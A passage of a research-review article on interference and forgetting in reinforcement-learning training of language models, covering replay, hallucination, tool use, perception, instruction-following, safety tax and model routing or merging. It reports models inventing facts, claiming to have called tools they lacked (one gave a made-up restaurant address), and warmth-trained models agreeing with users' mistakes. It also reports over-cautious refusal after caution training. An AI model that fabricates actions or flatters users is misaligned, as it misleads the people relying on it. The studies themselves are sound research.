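They did see such a collapse in another experiment, when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics data filtered to keep mainly harder problems. The model scored about 6 points higher on hard mathematics tests than with unfiltered data, but its HumanEval score was 73.1 instead of 82.3. HumanEval accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps, and even the 73.1 is the best score within 200 steps.

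**Model size** does not appear to explain much of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, which Yang and colleagues also used. But none of these studies repeated the test of training order on a large model, so size may still affect that result.

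**The starting model** seems to matter more. *To Mix or To Merge* first used supervised fine-tuning to train its base model on 14 million examples, over 2 million of them on science. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised the model's GPQA Diamond score from 42.7% to 58.5%, while reinforcement learning on science raised it only to 53.8%. In Yang's experiment, training on mathematics after science had the opposite effect. A model that already answers in the expected form has less to relearn, which also fits the gap between Li's base and instruction-tuned models.

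Reinforcement learning on new tasks can still lower a model's scores on earlier ones, even if the model was fine-tuned first. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. They used GRPO to train it on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after writing.

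The researchers then gave the finished model a short extra stage of mathematics training. Its mathematics score returned to 66.0, and no other score fell by more than 0.6 points. The ability came back so quickly that most of it was probably still in the network. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

During joint training, the gradients of mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles. The formula in the first section would therefore predict almost no harm, but that formula is only a first approximation. If later training moves the parameters by δ, a fuller version for the error on mathematics is

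ΔL ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of that error and H its curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes in each direction. After a model has finished training on mathematics, g is close to zero, so the curvature term can decide the damage. Moving by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.005 to the error. The same move in a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.5.

Ding and colleagues looked for the harmful changes in network units that are active in both subjects. They picked the units that question-answering training had changed a lot, and in a direction that conflicted with mathematics. Returning 9.8% of the units to their earlier values, without any training, recovered 57% of the mathematics score lost during the question-answering stage and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. At the end of the mathematics stage, the curvature in this direction was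 4.5 to 7.4 times that in random directions, but this difference was not stable, because the curvature changed sign at later points in training.

These losses are compatible with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, since a smaller loss can still be 9 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes NVIDIA models trained on one subject at a time, suggests that forgetting may still occur when a new reward conflicts sharply with an old one on similar prompts, for example by favouring short answers after training on detailed reasoning. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reports a case of this kind. Some training stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could lower its mathematics scores.

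### Forgetting within one subject

A model can also forget while it trains on a fixed set of questions in a single subject. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to the way reinforcement learning changes its own training data. GRPO skips questions on which all answers earn the same reward, so easy questions drop out as the model improves and harder ones come in. The model's answers, which it trains on, change too. In effect, the model trains on a series of different datasets, much as if its developer had switched subjects.

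An average score hides this, because gains on some questions cover losses on others. Shen and colleagues therefore track each question's success rate, meaning the share of sampled answers that are right, at regular points in training. They define two quantities, each averaged over all questions:

attained gain = best success rate so far − success rate at the start

unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − current success rate

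The change in the average score is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose a test has two questions. The model's success rate on one goes from 20% to 80% and back to 50%, and on the other it goes from 0% to 60% and stays there. The attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 15, and the average score rises by 45 points, from 10% to 55%.

The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so a model that never forgot anything would still seem to have forgotten something. To reduce this bias, the researchers used half of the sampled answers to find the point in training where the model did best on each question, and the other half to measure its success rate at that point.

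To test whether the order of the training data causes forgetting, the researchers ran GRPO and saved every answer that scored above its group's average. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train two fresh copies of the starting model on these answers, one in the order the original run produced them and the other in random order. Any difference between the two copies beyond chance must come from the order.

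With Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on coding, both copies started at 23.8%:

| Order of the answers | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2 |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0 |

The copy trained in the original order learned more along the way but lost so much of it that it finished almost 4 points lower. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, but a lower final score in only four. In the other two, the extra learning outweighed the extra forgetting.

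### What replay repairs

Because the model writes its answers during training, a developer cannot shuffle them in advance, but can save the correct ones and train on them again. Shen and colleagues added such replay to GRPO. At each step, the model also trains to make a sample of its earlier correct answers more likely, and this term has a weight of 0.1 in the objective. The sampling favours questions that the model has recently got wrong most often. After a question is replayed, its chance of selection drops to zero, then recovers over one pass through the data.

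The table gives three of their eight settings. The last column is the chance that the model gets at least one right answer in 64 tries, which shows how many questions it can still solve.

| Model and subject | Training | Score on one try | Unrecovered loss | Right within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, mathematics | None | 23.7 | | 77.3 |
| | GRPO | 34.4 | 17.5 | 68.8 |
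| | GRPO with replay | 41.3 | 4.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, coding | None | 23.8 | | 80.8 |
| | GRPO | 60.5 | 9.1 | 69.8 |
| | GRPO with replay | 59.6 | 6.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, letter arithmetic | None | 0.4 | | 22.4 |
| | GRPO | 31.8 | 0.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO with replay | 58.6 | 1.7 | 59.4 |

On mathematics, the larger Qwen model gained 28.2 points at one time or another with ordinary GRPO, but lost 17.5 of them. Replay cut the loss to 4.5 points and raised the final score by 7 points. In all eight settings, the model with replay was also more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

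The problem was extreme in letter arithmetic, in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit. With ordinary GRPO, the model had nearly stopped learning after about 150 steps. It had forgotten how to solve some puzzles and no longer produced any right answers to them, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Replay kept those puzzles in the training. Unrecovered loss was slightly higher with replay, but only because the model trained without it had learned so little that it had little to lose.

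In the mathematics and coding runs, replay greatly reduced forgetting, but the model also learned somewhat less. Even with replay, its chance of a right answer within 64 tries stayed 1 to 3 points below that of the untrained model.

A KL penalty that holds the model close to its starting point worked less well. On mathematics, it limited learning and still left more unrecovered loss than replay, probably because it protects only what the model could do at the start. On coding, a strong penalty preserved the model's initial abilities but sharply reduced its gains.

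All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Shen and colleagues expect larger ones to have the same problem, perhaps less severely, but did not test any.

### Mixing, ordering and repairing in practice

For a developer who has all the data from the start, one training run on a mix of all of it is the best default. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a mixed run averaged 61.2 over nine benchmarks, while a model trained to imitate five specialist models averaged 61.6. The mixed run took 58% as much computing time as the specialist approach.

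Training a model on a mixture of subjects does not always work as well as training on each one separately. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned mathematics, chat and instruction following clearly less well from a four-subject mixture than from separate runs. The gap was smaller for code.

Before attributing such a gap to interference, the developer should check that the model trained as much on each subject in the mixture as it would have on that subject alone. In Li's experiments, a mixture of mathematics, code and puzzles had the best overall average but scored only 49.7 on puzzles, compared with 62.0 for a model trained on puzzles alone. However, runs that included mathematics made 12 passes through the data, while the puzzle-only run made 25, which may explain much of the gap.

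*To Mix or To Merge* also found that mixed training made the model worse at judging whether its own step-by-step solutions were correct, a decline that the nine benchmarks did not reveal. The fine-tuned model scored 83.3 on this test before reinforcement learning, and the mixed model scored 58.1. A model made by averaging the specialists' parameters scored 82.3. Developers who rely on a model to check its own work should therefore test that ability separately, and may prefer to train specialists and merge them.

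Subjects can't be mixed when a new one is added after the model has finished training on the others. It is then worth testing different orders on a small scale, since Yang's best and worst sequences of the same three subjects differed by almost 14 points on average. Sequences with mathematics before science beat those with science before mathematics every time, but this was in one small base model and may not hold for others. *Nemotron-Cascade* recommends going from general subjects, such as chat and instruction following, to specialised ones, such as mathematics and code. The chat-and-mathematics experiments are consistent with this, since Ding's sequence ended with creative writing and made the model worse at mathematics.

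Whatever the order of training, the developer should retest every subject after the last stage and give a short refresher in any whose score has dropped. Ding and colleagues compared a refresher in mathematics alone with one in all four subjects. The mathematics refresher brought the mathematics score back to 66.0, and the general one brought it only to 63.5. Scores in the other three subjects were almost the same either way.

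Keeping the best version of the model for each subject during training also helps. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes how NVIDIA used these versions as teachers in a final stage, training the model to match each one on the subject it was chosen for.

Replay is worth adding to any long run with checkable answers, particularly if scores on individual questions rise and fall. Shen and colleagues tested it only within one subject at a time. Replaying old mathematics answers during a later writing stage would probably protect mathematical ability too, but they did not test this. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which answers were correct, so it is hard to use for skills such as chat or creative writing.

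## What reasoning training does to facts, tool use, perception and instructions

Mathematics, code and science can interfere with each other during reinforcement learning, but developers test all of them and can fix the problems they find. Other abilities get less attention. Studies have found that reasoning models are worse than other models at admitting when they don't know something, avoiding unsuitable tools, examining images and following formatting instructions.

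Each decline could mean that the model lost an ability or, as in the dispute over GPT-4, that it can still show the ability with another prompt or setting, without any change to its parameters. The reward may also never have covered the ability, in which case training on a few examples that reward it should bring it back.

### Invented facts

OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. OpenAI's system card compares them with the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people, and SimpleQA, which has about four thousand short factual questions. It counts how often each model was right and how often it invented an answer, which researchers call hallucination:

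| Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, invented | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

If these are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of the additional 29% that o3 answered, 12 points were right and 17 wrong. On that reading, o3 knew at least as much as o1 but attempted many more questions. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and that the cause needed more research. o4-mini's scores are weak evidence about reasoning training because it is a smaller model, and OpenAI expects smaller models to know less. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the change from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines.

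Reasoning doesn't always make a model guess more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. In SimpleQA results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a later small reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini was thus two points less accurate but made about a third as many errors.

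OpenAI blames scoring rules that reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k).

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers (k = 0), so a guess can't lower the score. With k = 1, a model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure, and with k = 3, only if it is at least 75% sure. Penalties can change which model ranks first, as they did for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience.

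### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually has the same flaw, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition problems, then tested them on problems that have no answer. In one answerable problem, the task is to find which number someone erased from the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, given the average of the rest. The unanswerable version omits that the list starts at 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

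The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before reasoning training and 8% after it. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The rate rose to 85%. It also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, although the training contained only mathematics.

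Restoring caution lowered accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 90% to 85%, a loss of 66 of 1,320 questions, too many to attribute to chance. On four harder tests, accuracy fell by 0 to 7 points. The share of unanswerable problems in the training mixture also needed tuning, since a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model learned little caution until that share reached 30%.

The 99% may partly reflect too much caution. All five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so nobody checked whether the model had also stopped answering factual questions it could get right. In a sample Shi and colleagues inspected, about 13% of the edited problems were not properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded the wrong response. Even so, a tenth of the data nearly tripled the rate. The model could evidently still decline to answer, but the original reward gave it no incentive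 to do so.

### Complete and partial training

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, surveyed research on why reasoning models invent things. They report that a complete pipeline, meaning supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions and then reinforcement learning, can reduce invention, whereas either stage alone tends to increase it. The evidence comes from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, who compared published reasoning models with versions that don't reason. These are some of their accuracy figures, in percent:

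| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero (7 billion) | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
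| Supervised fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. But the table shows only accuracy, not how often a model invents an answer instead of declining, and o3 had higher rates of both. Yao and colleagues also trained none of these models, so the groups differ in data and starting models as well as in stages. They acknowledge that a proper test would control for data and starting model.

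DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop on TriviaQA was probably not mainly a loss of knowledge. Its parameters had changed less than those of any other model that Yao and colleagues measured, and almost 300 times less than those of a model whose accuracy improved. In 14.7% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, the reasoning circled around one false idea until it reached the length limit, and in 4.3% the final answer contradicted the reasoning. Since 65.6% of all its answers were wrong, these faults can account for at most about 12 of the 20 lost points, and the causes of the rest are unknown.

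Yao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the network's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and concluded that partial training had erased some of this information. That result is hard to use because nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about complete pipelines. It compared several pairs of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, on TruthfulQA and two other hallucination tests, and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models. R1 is therefore evidence for both sides, perhaps because the tests differ. SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask a model to recall a fact, while TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular misconceptions, and part of the second study asked models to judge which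 answer was correct. Long reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact, but it can also create more chances to reach a false answer. Most of the 200 errors examined came from incorrect reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues call the question debated, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

### Invented tools

Models that work as agents call tools, such as a weather service or a calculator, by writing out a command. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested what happens when the right tool is missing. For each of 296 tools, they wrote one request that names the tool and gave the model no tools, and another that needs the tool and gave the model only an irrelevant one. The correct response is that the tool isn't available. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote that it had used the tool and gave the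 address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

They then trained this model with GRPO on tool tasks, once with an explicit reasoning step before each call and once without, keeping the data, reward and other settings the same. The last column gives the average reward on held-out tool tasks.

| Version of the model | Invention rate, no tool | Invention rate, wrong tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
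| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned also learned more, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06 for the model that didn't, and a model that gets better at calling tools may call them more often in every situation. The extra learning doesn't seem to explain the whole jump, because with no tool available, invention rose by about 2.4 points for each 0.01 of reward with reasoning and by 1.1 points without. Yin and colleagues could make a fairer comparison at equal reward, because they saved a copy of the reasoning model every 100 steps.

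Other experiments support part of their claim. Training on school arithmetic without tools also raised the invention rates. In all eight pairs of models with and without enhanced reasoning, the reasoning version invented more on both tests, though some gaps were tiny. Switching on thinking mode in Qwen3-8B raised the no-tool rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from 12 requests to 16. The largest pair, versions of Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters, had the lowest rates, but reasoning still raised them from 1.0% to 4.4% on one test and from 15.5% to 21.3% on the other.

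The trained model had not become generally worse at following instructions or using tools. Its IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate benchmark of tool calls rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Yin and colleagues also measured how similar the network's internal activity was before and after the arithmetic training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on arithmetic but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. Training on arithmetic had therefore changed how the network processes tool requests, though this doesn't prove that the change caused the inventions. In the model trained on tool tasks, activity changed about equally for both kinds of input.

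A simpler explanation is that every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so models were never rewarded for declining to call one. The prompt in the wrong-tool test also tells models to call functions, which makes the mistake more likely in all versions.

Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have barely helped. Preference training, which shows pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely, undid about 60% of the rise in the no-tool test but also lost almost half of the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invention unavoidably makes a model less useful. Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested only these two remedies, both after the rise had occurred. Shi and colleagues rewarded caution during reinforcement learning and lost much less usefulness. The obvious next test would be to include requests that lack the necessary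 tools in the training.

### Perception

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on reasoning problems and reported a 7% drop on a perception task. The clearest loss was on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a request refers to. They also trained copies that replayed general data, such as images with labelled objects:

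| Training | LISA | VizWiz (photos from blind people) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MMMU-Pro (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 62.5 | 38.6 | 33.9 |
| With replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| With replay and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 53.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| With replay and changing weights | 67.2 | 62.0 | 39.7 | 34.2 |

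Of the nine vision benchmarks, only LISA fell by more than a point after reasoning training, and the score on everyday photographs rose by almost 12 points. Simple replay restored the LISA score completely but lost some of the gains on other benchmarks. Replay with changing weights kept nearly all of those gains.

That version gives each training objective k, such as correct reasoning or the right answer format, a weight proportional to

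exp((c_k + i_k) / 5),

where c_k is the objective's recent rate of improvement and i_k its instability. An objective that has stopped improving has c_k ≈ 1. Late in training, i_k was about 0 for the format reward and 0.3 for the reasoning reward, so the second weight was only about 6% larger (e^0.06 ≈ 1.06). It is surprising that so small a difference added two points on LISA and almost eight on VizWiz. Some of the benefit may be variation between runs.

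Part of the LISA loss may also come from a habit of reasoning at length. When Phan and colleagues rewarded reasoning on a segmentation task, the model soon cut its reasoning from several hundred characters to almost none, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't help there. A model trained only on reasoning problems has no chance to learn this. Answer formats can also distort such tests. The reasoning model Vision-R1-7B scored 0.00 on a test of science diagrams where similar models scored 60 to 75, a gap too large for worse perception to plausibly explain.

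The 67% drop in counting that Kumar and colleagues found after training on medical images looks more like real damage. The model's reasoning was still fluent and well structured, but it no longer matched the picture. The model listed objects that weren't there, took shortcuts or stopped checking its count.

Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on random tokens reduced this loss to 0.3%. Adding this penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the same images cut the worst loss on any benchmark from 78.8% to 9.1%. The random sequences contained only text and never passed through the image encoder, yet they protected counting, so most of the damage was probably in the layers that interpret the encoded image. Anchors made of real examples were less dependable on new tests. They preserved the model's ability to read text in images, which the examples covered, but not its ability to understand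 diagrams, which they didn't cover.

### Following instructions

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes IFEval as a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. Under strict scoring, a response fails if it breaks any instruction in its prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for an answer in a structured data format, a response that puts a friendly sentence before the data fails.

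*When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Thirteen of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned, with Llama3-8B-Instruct falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. All 14 did worse on ComplexBench, which combines several instructions in one request. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so the models hadn't lost the ability to follow instructions but showed it less when they reasoned first.

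The paper also found lower scores in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, but the two groups were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The tool experiment tests the effect of training more cleanly. Training greatly improved reasoning skill but lowered scores by 2.6 points on IFEval, about 13 prompts, and by 1.4 points on ComplexBench. Losses that small could be noise.

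*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), however, cites work in which training models to write thoughts before answering improved their general instruction-following. The paper treats instruction-following as a mixture of different demands. Planning an answer may help a model satisfy several conditions at once, but the model can easily break a strict rule about wording or length after pages of reasoning. Users who need exact formats can test a model with thinking switched off before replacing the model.

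### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied a common two-stage way to build a safe reasoning model. The first stage, reasoning training, improved reasoning but made the model less safe. The second stage, safety training, made the model safe again but weakened its reasoning. This resembles the alignment tax that OpenAI found with InstructGPT, except that the weakened ability was the one the developer had just trained.

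Whether the cost is inevitable depends partly on the definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" impose on general performance. It reports that, with two sets of safety examples, the better safety result came with the larger loss of other abilities. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead compares reasoning performance J before and after safety training,

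tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after)),

which can be zero. This is the more useful definition because it makes the matter an empirical question.

Several methods try to reduce the safety tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group found a better balance between safety and reasoning by using safety examples with shorter reasoning, and another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects requests of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Such requests suit methods like GRPO, which learn nothing from a request when all its answers earn the same reward. The earlier survey found that remedies tend to leave a small loss.

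Commercial models suggest that safety and reasoning can improve together if the developer trains for both. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through its safety rules before answering. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o3 responded safely 92% of the time, the same as o1, though it was stronger at reasoning. This result doesn't show how strong o3 would have been without safety training. Easier tests are even less informative, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes the company's older standard ones as "relatively saturated." The best explanation for the loss of safety during reasoning training is that the reward ignores safety, because later safety training restores it. That safety training then reduces reasoning through interference, by an amount that varies with the training examples.

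### Warmth and reliability

Other kinds of late-stage training can also have side effects on accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer made more errors and agreed with users more readily. The errors don't seem to come from the training answers. The researchers had a model add reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings to existing answers, with instructions to keep every factual detail, leave code and equations unchanged and add little text.

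If the rewriter followed these instructions, the training data contained the same facts in a kinder tone. The models probably still knew the facts but stated them less often, because a habit of validating feelings can spread to validating mistaken beliefs. A researcher could test this by asking the warm model the same questions with an instruction to answer in one neutral sentence. If the errors disappeared, the model would still have the knowledge. A developer who wants both warmth and accuracy could then add training examples in which a warm answer corrects the user.

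## Choosing one model or several

When better training examples can't resolve a conflict like the one between warmth and accuracy, a developer can train a separate model for each job or build one system with specialised parts. Buyers have a related choice about which of the models on sale to use for which work. In an invented example that applies to both decisions, model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 72 on coding and 70 on writing.

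### Ways to divide the work

Separate models avoid interference, because training on code doesn't change the writing model's parameters. But the developer has to train, test and run each one, loses any transfer between subjects, and leaves users to work out which model they need. The gain from separate models can also be small. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a single run on mixed data came within half a point of a model trained to imitate five specialists.

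With **routing**, users don't have to choose a model, because a program called a router reads each request and sends it to one of several models. A perfect router for A and B would score 80 on coding and 70 on writing, which neither model does alone. If half of the requests are coding and the router sorts 90% of them correctly, the average score is 74.1, compared with 70 for A alone and 71 for B alone. But a router can misclassify requests, as the filter on Claude Fable 5 may have done by labeling debugging as hacking.

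People often save money by sending easier tasks to cheaper models. Vaughan (2026), in *Model Routing Patterns for Codex CLI*, lists July prices for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. The strongest, Sol, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while the cheapest, Luna, costs $1 and $6. A task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens therefore costs 80 cents on Sol and 16 cents on Luna. Sending 60% of such tasks to Luna and the rest to Sol cuts the average to about 42 cents.

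Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a job can cancel the saving, because providers charge much less for input that the same model has recently processed. According to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, costs $0.40 per million tokens for such input and $8 for new input. The cheaper GPT‑6.2 Sol costs $2 for new input. Continuing a 200,000-token conversation with Astra costs 8 cents in input, while switching to Sol costs 40 cents because the whole conversation is new input for it. A router does better to choose a model at the start of a job.

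**Mixture-of-experts layers** put the division inside one network. Such a layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. For an input x, the output is

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x),

where E_i is the output of expert i, g_i is the weight the gate gives it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. The April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had 235 billion parameters and used 22 billion of them for any one token, according to Nebius (2025). Its Qwen4-Max of November 2026 has 2.4 trillion and uses 71 billion, or about 3%.

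This design raises the capacity limit without a proportional increase in calculation per token. It may also reduce interference, because a training step changes only the experts that the gate chose. However, all subjects still share the other layers, and an expert won't necessarily specialise in a recognisable subject such as coding. The main drawback is memory use. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen4-Max takes up 4.8 terabytes, all of which must be ready in case the gate selects it.

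**Weight merging** combines the parameters of separate specialists into one network. Suppose one copy of a model has learned coding and another has learned writing, and the changes for one subject don't affect the other. Averaging the copies keeps half of each change, which can preserve about 75% of each gain, as stopping training halfway can. The merged network costs no more to run than one specialist, and the developer can add another specialist later without repeating the earlier training.

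The copies being averaged must start from the same pretrained network. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce the same output, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Two large networks trained separately can likewise store the same skill in incompatible forms.

A model with a **switchable reasoning mode** can either answer at once or work through a problem first, depending on a setting. The developer trains one set of parameters to do both. This avoids building and storing a second model, but the two behaviors have to share those parameters, and someone has to choose the mode for each request.

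### Alibaba splits Qwen3

The Qwen3 models of April 2025 let users turn on a thinking mode by pressing a button on the Qwen website or typing "/think" before a prompt. VentureBeat called this flexible but said it left the decision to users and sometimes led to inconsistent behaviour.

Alibaba stopped combining direct answers and reasoning in one model on 21 July 2025, according to ActuIA. The Qwen team wrote that, after talking with its community, it would train "Instruct and Thinking models separately" to get the best quality possible. It first released an updated model that answers directly, then a reasoning version. Alibaba also released Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion parameters.

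The separate models were good but not clearly better than their rivals. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* reports that the reasoning model came first on 7 of 23 benchmarks against other reasoning models. On the science test GPQA it scored 81.1%, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (86.4%) and OpenAI's o3 (83.3%). Qwen3-Coder solved 67% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than Kimi K2 and slightly fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. Separation also didn't help on every task. When Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, asked a smaller pair of models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the reasoning model did much worse than its partner.

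The Qwen team said the update greatly improved quality, but this is weak evidence that the shared parameters had been the problem. The team had three more months to work on data and training, and its statement included no results for a switchable model trained the same way.

By late 2026 the flagship was a single model again, at least in the sense that one set of parameters works at several levels of reasoning effort. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the High and Xhigh levels used 35% and 24% fewer tokens, respectively, than the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, for equal performance on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks. An effort setting is easier for one set of parameters to support than the old switch was, because the model reasons at both levels and only the amount differs.

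Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). But it led only four of the 16 published benchmarks, according to a Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

### OpenAI folds Codex into its main line

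OpenAI, by contrast, for a time sold separate models for its programming tool, Codex. An older version of its *Codex Models* lists three: GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long projects and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The gap between the Codex and general models narrowed in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Kundu's *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself* describes it as a single model that codes like GPT-5.2-Codex but also reasons and handles professional subjects as well as the general GPT-5.2.

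OpenAI completed the merger a month later with GPT-5.4. It said that the model incorporated the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the name was partly meant "to simplify the choice between models". In an April post that Willison (2026) quoted, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex because there was "no separate coding line anymore".

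OpenAI reported little loss in coding ability after the merger. Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 rose from 56.8% to 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, and by 12 points on GDPval. It fell from 77.3% to 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skill, a difference of about two of the test's 89 tasks. OpenAI reported that the next merged model scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, so any loss of command-line skill from combining the lines lasted one release. The company may still have given up some coding ability by merging them, since it is unknown what a dedicated GPT-5.4-Codex would have scored.

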